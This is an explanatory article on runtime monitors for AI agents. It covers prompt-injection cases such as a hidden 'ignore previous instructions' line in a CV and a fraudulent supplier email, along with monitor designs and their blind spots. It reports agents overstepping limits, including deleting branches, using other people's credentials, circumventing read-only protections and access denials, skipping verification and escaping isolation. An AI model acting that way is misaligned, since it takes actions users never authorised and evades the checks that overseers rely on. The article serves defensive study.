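# Monitoring an AI agent by comparing what it was asked and has read with what it does

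## How agents act, why they go wrong, and where a monitor sits

A runtime monitor for an AI agent is a program, often a second language model, that checks the agent's actions while the agent works or soon afterwards. It compares each action with the request the agent received and the material the agent has read since, and it can stop an action that the request does not cover. Developers build such monitors because agents run commands, change files, send messages and, in some businesses, move money, so an error may take effect before anyone notices it.

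### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". For example, a hypothetical accounts assistant has access to a company's inbox, supplier records and bank account. A clerk asks it to pay this month's supplier invoices. The software around the model combines this request with the developer's standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends all of this text to the model.

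The model then produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, send a message, change a file or use a service. A tool call names a tool and gives its arguments, such as "read email" with a folder and a range of dates. The surrounding software, not the model, runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which produces the next call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In Codex, one request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the cycle ends only when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call.

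A model's context is the text it can read when it chooses an action. After a few rounds, the accounts assistant's context holds the developer's instructions, the clerk's request, the assistant's own earlier calls, and every invoice and email it has opened. The context is not always a full record of the work, because its length is limited. Bolin explains that Codex replaces a history that grows too long with a condensed version.

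Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, a proposed defence for agents, put the loop into mathematical form. In slightly lighter notation than theirs, let *c* be the context, *o* the state of the outside world (the inbox, the ledger, the bank balance) and *a* an action. One turn of the loop is then:

*a* = M(*c*)

*c*′ = U(*a*, *c*)

*o*′ = E(*a*, *o*)

M is the model, which chooses an action based on the context. U updates the context with the tool's output, and E applies the action's effects to the world. The next turn starts from *c*′ and *o*′.

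M takes *c* as a whole, so the clerk's request is only one of the pieces of text that influence the action. The two updates also differ in how easy they are to reverse. The software can delete a line from the context, but a bank transfer may be impossible to undo. The formula for U omits *o*, although the new context also depends on it, because what comes back from an inbox depends on who has written to it. Anyone who can email the company can therefore write part of *c*.

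### Instructions and data

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection, in which an outsider slips commands into the data a model reads, with SQL injection, in which a website visitor types database commands into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by passing the form's contents to the database through a channel that the database never interprets as commands. A language model has no such channel, because it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from information.

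Developers label the parts of the context. Codex, for example, gives each item a role such as "developer" or "user", and the roles have an order of priority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models internally represented text that sounded like a user as user text, even when it was labelled as tool output. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on identical passages under different role labels, so the probes could tell the passages apart only by their labels. They then relabelled real users' messages from 200 conversations as tool output. Across four models, the probes still classed the messages as user text with an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, and as tool output with at most 20 percent.

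The same misperception predicted whether the agent obeyed a command planted in a web page. In 1,000 trials, the agent obeyed 2 percent of the commands that registered least strongly as user text and 70 percent of those that registered most strongly. Ye and colleagues probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest current systems.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, to divert it from the user's task to the attacker's. David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV to ignore previous instructions and approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker likewise doesn't control the request, the software or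 the model, but can send an email or edit a shared document. The planted text may remain in the context for many steps before it affects a tool call. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only once the unauthorised action takes effect in the outside world, which means *o* has changed in the notation above.

Agents often can't do their work if they ignore every direction they find in what they read. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, surveyed 78 papers and found that defences and benchmarks largely overlook tasks in which the user expects the agent to act on what it finds. Many defences scored well by suppressing that material but failed on tasks that depended on it. The accounts assistant has such a task, because the amounts, the due dates and often the account numbers are in the invoices, and the clerk's request contains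 none of them.

### One email, two versions

Among the invoices, the assistant opens an email that appears to come from a regular supplier, a printing firm. According to the email, the firm has changed banks and wants this payment and all later ones sent to a new account. The assistant issues a tool call to pay £4,200 to that account.

In the harmless version, the printer has changed banks, its bookkeeper wrote the email, and the printer gets paid. In the hostile version, a fraudster wrote the same email and the money is lost. The clerk's request, the text of the email and the payment call are identical in both versions.

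Fraud of this general kind is common against human staff. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails in which the sender posed as each target company's chief executive and asked its accounts department to pay nearly $50,000. Attackers have begun to target AI systems too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. The same month, Sublime Security, which sells email protection, reported an invoice fraud with injections aimed at email agents.

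RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a London security think tank, describes a hypothetical case similar to the printer's email. A very small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000, and hidden text in one of them directs the agent to new bank details. Hidden text is easier to defend against because an honest supplier has no reason to conceal its account number, whereas the printer's email is in plain sight and looks like ordinary business. The commentary also separates the authority to pay known suppliers at verified details from a wider discretion to choose who receives money. Whether the clerk granted the first or the second is a question of authorisation, which means permission for a specific action. An action can be useful for the task without being authorised.

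### Four causes of a dangerous action

Fraud is only one cause of bad payments. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor in the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

An overeager action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user allowed. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. The third cause is prompt injection, and the fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see misalignment of this kind in practice at the time, although it checks every model it releases for it. *Agent Security is a Systems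 Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, cites an incident with no outside attacker, in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got out of their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

Each cause could send the printer's £4,200 to the wrong account. An overeager assistant whose first payment bounced might find an account number in old correspondence and try that. A mistaken one might confuse two suppliers with similar names. An injected one follows the fraudster's email, and a misaligned one might divert the money for its own purposes. All four would produce much the same tool call, a payment to an account that is not in the supplier's record.

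A monitor can stop that call without knowing what caused it. Anthropic writes, "In all four cases, the defense is to block the action". The damage happens when E changes the world, and what went on inside M beforehand does not affect whether the clerk's request covers this payment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also aims to prevent prohibited actions regardless of their cause, and it does not count an action blocked before it runs as a security violation. The cause still matters for cleanup, because someone should search the other inboxes for the same email after an injection, which would be wasted effort after a mix-up between suppliers.

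A monitor that judges only the action and ignores its cause, however, cannot use signs of hostility to detect a problem, and an overeager agent shows none. Anthropic describes overeager actions as looking like reasonable problem-solving that goes beyond what the user authorised.

### Where the monitor sits

Each defence acts at a different point in the formal model. Training changes M. Filtering what the agent reads changes what U adds to the context. A sandbox limits what E can do. A real-time monitor acts after *a* is chosen and before E executes it, and if the monitor blocks the action, *o* does not change.

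Developers train models to rank the user's instructions above anything in the data that resembles an instruction. This reduces the number of successful attacks, but David C expects that it may never eliminate them, because the training adds a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. Most companies that deploy agents also cannot train the model this way, because they rent it.

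Filters catch some attacks earlier. Claude Code's auto mode has a filter that scans tool results before they enter the context and attaches a warning to anything that looks like a hijacking attempt. But attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, so filters miss some. A filter also has nothing to catch when the agent is overeager or mistaken, because the text the agent read was harmless. It would find little to flag in the printer's email either, since suppliers do change banks.

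A sandbox is a restricted environment in which ordinary software limits access to files and the network. Its great merit is that it does not rely on any model's judgement. However, its limits tend to be coarse, and they cover only what someone has put inside them. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the agent's own command-line tool, while tools from other suppliers must provide their own guardrails. Anthropic adds that every new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. The accounts assistant has to reach the bank to do its job, and a sandbox that lets it make payments also lets it pay the wrong account. The company could restrict payments to a fixed list of accounts, which would block payments to the fraudster but also to the real printer until a person updated the list.

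*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* favours this stricter style. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and having a reference monitor, a small protected piece of software that the agent can't bypass, check every request against an explicit policy. The paper also concedes that the policy is hard to write. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can write down its permissions in advance, whereas an agent's task arrives in everyday language and changes as the work goes on. Translating such a request reliably into formal rules is still an open research problem. A monitor that is itself a language model can work from the clerk's sentence directly, but it can also misread it. The sensible course is to set hard limits wherever someone can state them and use a judging model for the rest.

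Software engineers used the same basic arrangement long before AI agents. They call it runtime verification, a name that dates from a 2001 workshop. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roșu did early work on it for spacecraft software at NASA's Ames Research Center. An engineer states a property in a formal language, and a tool turns it into a monitor. The running program sends events to the monitor, which returns a verdict either during the run or later from the logs. In a textbook example, a program working through a list must check that another item exists before fetching it. The monitor follows the sequence of calls and reports an error if the program fetches an item without checking first. Because the monitor examines only one run, nobody has to analyse everything the program might ever do, but a clean verdict applies only to that run.

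Agent monitors keep this arrangement but have no formal property to check. The rule "check before you fetch" has one meaning, but the instruction "pay this month's supplier invoices" doesn't specify whether a new account number is acceptable.

### Misses and false alarms

A monitor of this kind can miss a dangerous action, such as the payment to the fraudster, or raise a false alarm by blocking a harmless one, such as the payment to the real printer. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Anthropic reports these as the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate.

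Suppose the assistant attempts 2,010 payments in a year, 10 of which would go to fraudsters. A monitor that stops 8 of those 10 has a miss rate of 20 percent. If it also stops 20 of the 2,000 harmless payments, its false alarm rate is 1 percent, but 20 of its 28 alarms are false. Because dangerous actions are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. A clerk who deals with alarms all day may stop reading them closely. Before auto mode, Claude Code users received requests to approve actions one by one, and they accepted 93 percent of them.

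A monitor can avoid every miss by blocking all payments, or every false alarm by allowing them all, but lowering both rates together is hard. The two versions of the printer's email show why. If the monitor receives only the clerk's request and the payment call, its input is the same in both versions, so it has no basis for blocking one payment and allowing the other. If it blocks both, it raises a false alarm on the real printer, and if it allows both, it misses the fraud. To get both right, it needs another fact, such as the account number in the supplier's record or the true sender of the email.

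## When a request authorises an action

The accounts assistant has to fill in whatever the clerk's instruction leaves out, and a monitor has to decide which of the resulting payments the instruction authorises. Let *A* be the set of actions that a request authorises, explicitly or by implication. The monitor tests whether a proposed action *a* belongs to *A*.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this set to define an overeager action. An action is overeager if it lies outside *A* and either changes something (a file, a process, a network connection) or reads data that the researchers had listed in advance as sensitive, such as stored credentials. Reading ordinary files therefore doesn't count, even if nobody asked for it. The definition is precise except for *A*. Qu and colleagues could specify *A* for each test scenario because they designed the scenarios, but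 a deployed monitor has to infer it from a sentence or two of everyday language.

### Relevant, useful, approved, authorised

A test for authorisation can easily end up checking something simpler without anyone noticing. It might check whether an action is relevant, meaning that it concerns the subject of the task, or useful, meaning that it brings the goal nearer. It might also check whether the user would approve the action if asked, rather than whether the user has authorised it.

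*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an action that is relevant to a request but doesn't help fulfil it. A user wants an email sent to Alice to confirm a meeting, and the assistant addresses the confirmation to Bob instead.

An action can help complete a task and still be one the user would refuse. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) asked coding agents to submit changes for review, but the server rejected the agent's login, and a colleague's working credentials were in a nearby file. In one run, the agent submitted the changes from the colleague's account. The user, played by another model, objected that this would notify the colleague's team and credit her with the work. Across three models, agents used the colleague's credentials in 1% to 6% of runs. The true tendency may be higher, because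 in some runs the agent never came across the credentials.

An action may be unauthorised even if the user would approve of it. *AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking agent that notices a rise in the customer's salary and adjusts the loan payments to match. Some customers would approve of this change, but the customer had not asked for it, and Sequeira and colleagues count it as a departure from the user's intent.

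Hypothetical approval is a poor substitute for authorisation because it depends on what the user knows when asked. A clerk who has just read the fraudster's email might approve the £4,200 payment but refuse it after phoning the printer. Authorisation also doesn't guarantee approval. The instruction to pay this month's invoices covers one that the clerk has forgotten is in dispute, even though the clerk would object to that payment if reminded.

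Authorisation also differs from what the software permits. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that caps an agent's spending at $500 per transaction. If a user tells the agent to pay $100, it is not authorised to pay $499, even though the cap allows it. Agents often use more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents over 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a tool with excessive privileges in more than 30 percent of cases, although a more limited one would have worked.

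### Checking an action against the goal

Jia and colleagues built Task Shield to stop indirect prompt injection. They proposed that a defence should look at whether an instruction serves the user's task, and leave aside whether it seems harmful. A language model first extracts every instruction from each message in the conversation, including implicit ones. The user's instructions become a list of goals, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. For any other instruction or proposed tool call *e*, the model estimates how much it contributes to each goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software adds up the estimates:

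*C*(*e*) = *c*(*e*, *t*₁) + … + *c*(*e*, *t*ₙ)

If the total is zero, Task Shield withholds the tool call, warns the agent and reminds it of the user's goals. Partial contributions count toward the total. For example, when the user wants a meeting room booked, looking up which rooms are free scores high even though it doesn't book one. A search through recent files gets a middling score, as a reasonable attempt, if the user wants the project budget shared.

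Jia and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. With GPT-4o as both agent and checker, the strongest attack succeeded in 2.07 percent of cases, down from 47.69 percent without a defence. The agent also completed 69.79 percent of its tasks under attack, up from 50.08 percent without a defence. Of the four kinds of task, banking still had the highest attack success rate, at 6.25 percent. They ran each task only once, and they acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the checker could succeed more often.

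AlignmentCheck, released by Meta in 2025, judges the agent's record as a whole. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents it as one of a set of open-source safeguards. Given a few worked examples, a model compares the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and output with the objective in the user's first message. If they drift from that objective, LlamaFirewall stops the agent. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation, reading the entire record helps to catch injections that look harmless when each step is read alone.

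*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that AlignmentCheck detected 83 percent of the attacks in Meta's in-house dataset, with a false alarm rate of 2.5 percent. On AgentDojo, the whole LlamaFirewall system, which also filters incoming text, reduced the attack success rate from 17.6 percent to 1.7 percent. Chennabasappa and colleagues called AlignmentCheck "still experimental", although Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in production.

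Both methods suit an injected agent, because an attacker's goal usually has little to do with the user's, but they suit an overeager agent much less well. In one scenario from Qu and colleagues, a user casually asks for a folder to be tidied. It holds two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of the company's production credentials. Claude Code deleted all five. Deleting the backup does make the folder tidier, so the action contributes to the goal and the agent hasn't drifted from it. The payment to the printer's new account also contributes to its goal, paying the supplier invoices, so a test of usefulness would probably allow both actions.

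### Deriving permissions from the request

Some developers try to work out *A* in advance. Before the agent reads anything, a model takes the request and the list of available tools and returns the permissions the task needs. Text in an email cannot influence this step because it isn't in the model's input.

The simplest result is a list of allowed tools. In tests by Jia and colleagues, such a filter reduced attack success on GPT-4o to 6.84 percent. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reports 1.5 percent with Qwen3-max, but the list often left out something the agent needed. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.3 to 48.3 percent. With GPT-4o that share rose slightly, so the effect on ordinary tasks appears to vary a good deal between models.

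A list of tool names is also too coarse for payments. The accounts assistant needs the payment tool, but putting that tool on the list doesn't limit who gets the money. Later systems therefore restrict the tools' arguments too. In *Progent* (2025), a model sets limits on each tool's parameters based on the user's query, then checks whether a tool's result calls for updating them. *ClawGuard* (2026) prompts a model for the smallest set of rules the task requires, covering websites, files and tools. If it is unclear whether the task needs an action, the model is told to prefer sending the action to the user over allowing it.

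ToolFence has the most detailed permissions of this kind. Each specifies a tool, the type of effect, the number of uses and a rule for every argument. A rule may require an argument to match a value in the request or in a trusted record, or to come from a named source that the agent consults during the task. If an argument carries no risk, the agent can choose its value. Ordinary software then checks each call against these permissions. If a call needs a permission outside the original set, a separate model reviews it, because no plan made at the start will cover every legitimate step.

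Li and colleagues reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2 percent to zero with Qwen3-max, while ordinary task completion fell by only 2 percentage points. Their defence was less effective on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, where 29.4 percent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 76.3 percent with no defence.

Whether the accounts assistant can pay the new account depends on the rule for the account number. The software blocks the payment if the number must come from the supplier's record, but allows it if the number may come from the supplier's latest correspondence. The clerk's sentence is compatible with both rules. The software enforces either rule without error, but a language model still has to choose which one to apply.

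Sharma and colleagues take the derivation furthest, holding that a concrete task authorises exactly the operations needed to carry it out faithfully. Suppose a user writes, "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". Chase's server turns this into a formula for the call it should receive, which is a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the Citi balance. If Citi certifies a balance of $400, Chase accepts a transfer of $100 to Citi and refuses any other amount or recipient. Any call that doesn't fit the formula goes to the user. On a benchmark they built from AgentDojo, the system accepted all 100 harmless tasks and blocked all 634 improper calls.

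Sharma and colleagues state that the perfect score assumes an unambiguous request. They treat ambiguity as a separate problem, but it is the main problem with the clerk's request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that the user may be the only person available to resolve the ambiguity, and may know nothing about security. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that researchers lack agreed criteria for judging such systems, and that a fair evaluation would count wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

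### Five incidents

Anthropic leaves the interpretation of requests to the monitor. Claude Code's monitor compares an action with a list of prohibited kinds of action, then a list of exceptions, then what the user has said. Its instructions distinguish an action the user authorised from one merely related to the user's goal. Under these instructions, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction to fix it.

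Five examples from the company's incident log show what the rule is for. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on the same code, kept on a programmer's own machine, a shared server or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. It had inferred that the request covered the server and that its pattern matched the right branches. The user may have meant only the local branches, and the deletion could not be undone, so Anthropic's monitor would block it.

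Another user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, chose the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but the agent guessed which job to cancel, and that job might have belonged to someone else.

The agent that met a login error and looked for other credentials inferred that any working credential would do. Anthropic objects that the credentials might have been issued for a different task. The user's request authorised the work and, by implication, use of the access the agent already had, but a login failure does not extend that access.

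In one of the remaining two incidents, an agent trying to share a script for debugging composed a command to post it on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing code. Asking for help with a bug does not imply consent to publish the script, and the user might have considered it confidential. In the other incident, a preliminary check failed during a deployment and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. It treated the check as an obstacle, although anyone else using the same infrastructure had to pass it before deploying.

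With the branches and the job, the user named an action and the agent guessed what to apply it to. With the failed login and the failed check, the agent took permission to reach a goal as permission to remove whatever stood in the way. An accounts assistant would make this second kind of mistake by overriding the bank's warning of a mismatch between the payee's name and the account to get an invoice paid.

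Lim and Neo found that agents usually try to override a barrier that nobody has explained. They asked for a feature that required editing a file they had made read-only, and the agents tried to get round the protection in 87 to 94 of every 100 runs. An agent could reasonably have taken the error for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Two of the three models then stopped trying entirely. The third, Kimi K3, still tried in 13 runs, sometimes after acknowledging the rule. Much of the overstepping, but not all of it, therefore came from missing information that a user can supply.

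Errico (2026) draws the line differently from Anthropic, which holds that "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for agent monitors, Errico treats "clean up my test data" as clear evidence that the user wants records deleted, and argues that blocking the deletion would frustrate legitimate work without making anyone safer. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because test data is usually disposable and a branch may hold the only copy of someone's work. But both requests use the same verb, so a monitor has to assess the value of what would be deleted before it can decide whether the request authorises the deletion. Errico also allows a monitor to suspend an action until it has more information, instead of permitting or refusing it.

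### Misjudged consent

Anthropic examined the overeager actions that its monitor had let through (17 percent of a small test set). In most cases, the monitor had correctly identified the dangerous action (a deletion, a change to infrastructure or the overwriting of shared history) but had wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

The session usually contained something that resembled consent. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The agent then force-pushed, overwriting the shared history of the code, and the monitor treated the user's remark as authorisation. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the monitor extended that approval to the new one. Anthropic describes the monitor as finding "approval-shaped evidence" without checking that it covers the full consequences of the action.

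Consent applies to a particular act, on a particular object, in the circumstances the user knew about. If the clerk confirmed a change of bank details for a stationery firm last month, that is good evidence that the clerk handles such changes, but not that the clerk has approved one for the printer. Similarly, the clerk may have written "yes, go ahead and pay the printer" in the morning, before the email about the new account arrived at noon. That message closely matches a payment to the new account, but the clerk had the old account in mind.

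This kind of error is harder to remove than a failure to notice danger. A force-push does the same thing whoever asks for it, so a developer can describe the danger once, in a rule that applies to every user. But whether a remark permits a force-push depends on the remark itself and on what came before it. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, probably because a stricter reading of consent also rejects actions that users did request. Delegation between agents makes the problem worse, because a subagent's instructions come from another agent but may look like consent from the user.

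Better evidence of consent helps at least the agent, which oversteps less often when the request states what it is allowed to do. Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the request included a paragraph stating this. GLM-4.6, running in Claude Code, overstepped in none of the scenarios with the paragraph and in 17.1 percent of those without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9 percent with the paragraph and 15.8 percent without it. These scenarios were chosen by hand, and the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set that also varied other features, so the first figures are best treated as an upper estimate.

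Besides misreading the scope of a request, agents sometimes treat a question as an instruction. In another of Lim and Neo's tests, the user only asked questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. One agent, asked whether a change was feasible, made the change. Depending on the model, agents edited files in 6% to 31% of runs. These figures include edits to comments and documentation, which a human reviewer of the results was inclined to overlook. A user might not mind if the monitor allowed such an edit, but the monitor should not treat a question about a bank transfer as permission to make the transfer.

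### How much the user leaves to the agent

The obvious objection to the conservative rule is that people delegate so that they don't have to specify everything. Taken literally, the rule would forbid the accounts assistant to choose which invoice to open first. Jia and colleagues describe a user who says, "Complete my to-do list tasks", when the list includes paying the electricity bill. The user never mentioned electricity to the agent but clearly wants the bill paid, and the agent can't carry out such a request without trusting something it has read.

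Sharma and colleagues offer the most developed version of this view. They compare an agent to an escrow company, which handles the money in a house purchase. The buyer signs one contract, and the company then pays the inspector and the seller as the contract provides, without asking the buyer about each payment. Those payments are authorised even though the company initiates them, but the contract does not allow the company to move the buyer's money next month.

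The objection is sound against a literal reading of the rule, but Anthropic does not apply the rule literally. The part of the monitor that judges consent does not check file reads, file searches, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Anthropic also exempts routine steps, such as installing software that the project already lists as required. The rule is therefore a default for actions that could do real damage. It gives the same answer as the escrow company's position when the task requires a particular step. The two differ when a request can be carried out in several ways with different consequences. In those cases, Sharma and colleagues also turn to the user, suggesting that the agent restate its understanding of the task and wait for confirmation, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary before booking.

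Asking before continuing has smaller drawbacks than the objection implies, judging by Qu and colleagues' comparison of four coding agents. OpenHands, which stops to ask, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, depending on the underlying model. The three more permissive agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 percent with their permission checks switched off. OpenHands still completed about 75 percent of its tasks, and the others completed 70 to 74 percent. The comparison makes OpenHands look somewhat better than it was, because Qu and colleagues left out its runs that timed out. They also did not measure how much of a person's time the questions would take. Users who approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's did before auto mode, would get little protection from being asked more often, so questions have to be rare enough that people read them.

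The conservative rule is therefore best suited to choices that the request leaves open, that could hurt someone and that are hard to reverse. The clerk has delegated the order in which the assistant opens the invoices, which is harmless and easy to change. Using the printer's new account number meets all three conditions, so on this reading the £4,200 payment is unauthorised in both versions of the email. If the printer really has changed banks, the clerk can clear up the false alarm by calling the number already on file.

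## What the monitor is shown

To judge whether the clerk's request covers a payment, a monitor needs evidence, and its developer decides how much of the agent's session to show it. The session has four ingredients: the user's messages (*u*), the agent's tool calls (*t*), the material the agent has read (*r*) and the agent's own words (*w*). The agent's words include its remarks to the user and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. A monitor J that receives only the user's messages and the tool calls computes

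verdict = J(*u*, *t*)

If J isn't shown *r* and *w*, it can't distinguish between sessions that differ only in those. But showing them to J could mislead it, because strangers may have written parts of *r*, and the agent under examination wrote all of *w*.

### The four ingredients

The user's messages are the monitor's main evidence of what the user authorised. Without them, a monitor can judge whether an action is dangerous in general, but not whether this user asked for it. The messages can mislead a monitor when they contain something that resembles consent. They may also contain other people's words. If the clerk pastes the printer's email into the request and adds "deal with this", the fraudster's text is part of a user message.

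Tool calls are harder to disguise, because the surrounding software runs what the call contains, whatever the agent has written about it. A payment call, for example, specifies an amount and an account number. But some calls reveal little on their own. When an agent runs a script, the command may contain only the script's name, so Anthropic instructs its monitor to look back at the earlier call in which the agent wrote the script. Calls can also include free text, such as the reference line on a payment, which may contain an outsider's words.

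What the agent has read can show where a value came from and whether the agent has misunderstood something. If the accounts assistant has opened the printer's entry in the supplier records, then *r* contains the old account number, and a monitor can detect that the payment uses a different one. But if the monitor is itself a language model, text that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor, and honest-looking text can mislead it. The printer's email gives a good reason for a new account number, and the hostile version gives the same reason. A monitor that reads the email may therefore be more likely to let the fraud through than one that doesn't.

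The agent's own words can reveal a bad plan, or a guess that the agent is about to treat as fact ("this is probably the right supplier"). But they can also persuade the monitor to accept a bad action. In Anthropic's examples, an agent writes that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, or that a target definitely belongs to the agent. The agent need not be lying, since an overeager agent may believe its own justification.

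### Anthropic's case for showing less

Claude Code's monitor receives only *u* and *t*. Anthropic removes the agent's messages, the results of its tool calls and the descriptions that accompany the calls, so only the executable part of each call remains. The agent therefore can't justify its actions to the monitor, which has to judge the actions themselves.

Removing the tool results is also the monitor's main protection against prompt injection, because hostile text usually enters a session through them. Anthropic argues that the monitor rarely needs them anyway. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send a project's secret keys to a web address "for validation". If the agent tries to do it, the monitor receives the call without the file, and nothing the user said covers sending secret keys to an outside address.

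That argument works when the harmful call stands out against the request, as sending secret keys to a stranger does in almost any coding session. A payment to the printer doesn't stand out, because the clerk asked the agent to pay the printer.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to what the monitor sees, but the monitor then did worse on a test set of real overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the decision. Either reason would be enough to cause the drop. Anthropic doesn't report separate figures for the messages and the tool results, so one of them may have caused most of the drop. The test set had only a few dozen actions, so a modest difference could also be partly luck.

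The monitor that received only the tool calls had the lowest miss rate and would have looked best on that measure alone, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic acknowledges that its choice makes it harder to trace where values came from. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the monitor can't determine whether the agent found that name by querying the system or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for robustness against injection. The limitation would matter more for the accounts assistant, because the clerk's request contains no account numbers. The monitor could determine from the earlier calls that the assistant opened the printer's record, but not what the record contained. For every payment that month, it couldn't determine whether the account number came from the record, came from an email or was made up.

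### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google made a similar choice for the agent in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that reads web pages and proposes actions, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or rejects each one before the browser carries it out. The Critic receives metadata about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. When it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can try another plan or, after repeated failures, return control to the user.

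Parker claims that a web page cannot poison the Critic *directly* under this design. A page could still influence it indirectly, through a narrow channel, because the planner reads the page and chooses the action that the metadata describe. Google Cloud says the Critic vetoes a hijacked action instantly, which makes it sound more certain than Parker does. Parker presents the Critic as one layer among several and gives no miss rate or false alarm rate for it.

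The Critic mainly checks whether an action serves the user's stated goal, so it has the same weakness as Task Shield and would probably approve a payment to the printer's new account.

Chrome has other safeguards that cover some of this gap. The agent is supposed to pause before a purchase, a payment or a message, and either get the user's permission or ask them to complete the step. Before the agent opens a banking site, ordinary software checks the address against a list of sensitive sites and requires confirmation. A separate classifier, running in parallel with the planner, reads the page content that the monitor isn't shown. It looks for signs of injection and can prevent actions based on content it judges hostile.

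### OpenAI's case for showing everything

OpenAI took the opposite approach with the coding agents its own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the entire session: the messages from the user, the developer and the agent, the chain of thought, and the tool calls and their outputs. The monitor reads each session within 30 minutes after it ends, assigns it a category and a severity level, and passes suspicious cases to people.

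In five months, OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. None of the real conversations reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. Less than 0.1 percent of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups, was not monitored.

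Even if there were only 20 million sessions, 1,000 alerts would be one per 20,000 sessions, or about seven a day over five months, which is few enough for people to investigate properly. But a small number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor misses little, and OpenAI says it cannot yet measure the miss rate with confidence on ordinary, open-ended work. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels, and it found further cases they had not reported. This check is useful but easy to pass, since employees tend to report what is already noticeable. OpenAI also reports a perfect score on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but acknowledges that the test is easier than real use in several respects.

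The monitor mostly found excessive persistence. In one session, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several times to get round the restriction, sometimes disguising the attempt, before it settled on an approach that respected it. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to its own instructions and rewrote them. Similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. A monitor that saw only one call at a time could easily have missed the pattern, because some of the steps looked harmless on their own.

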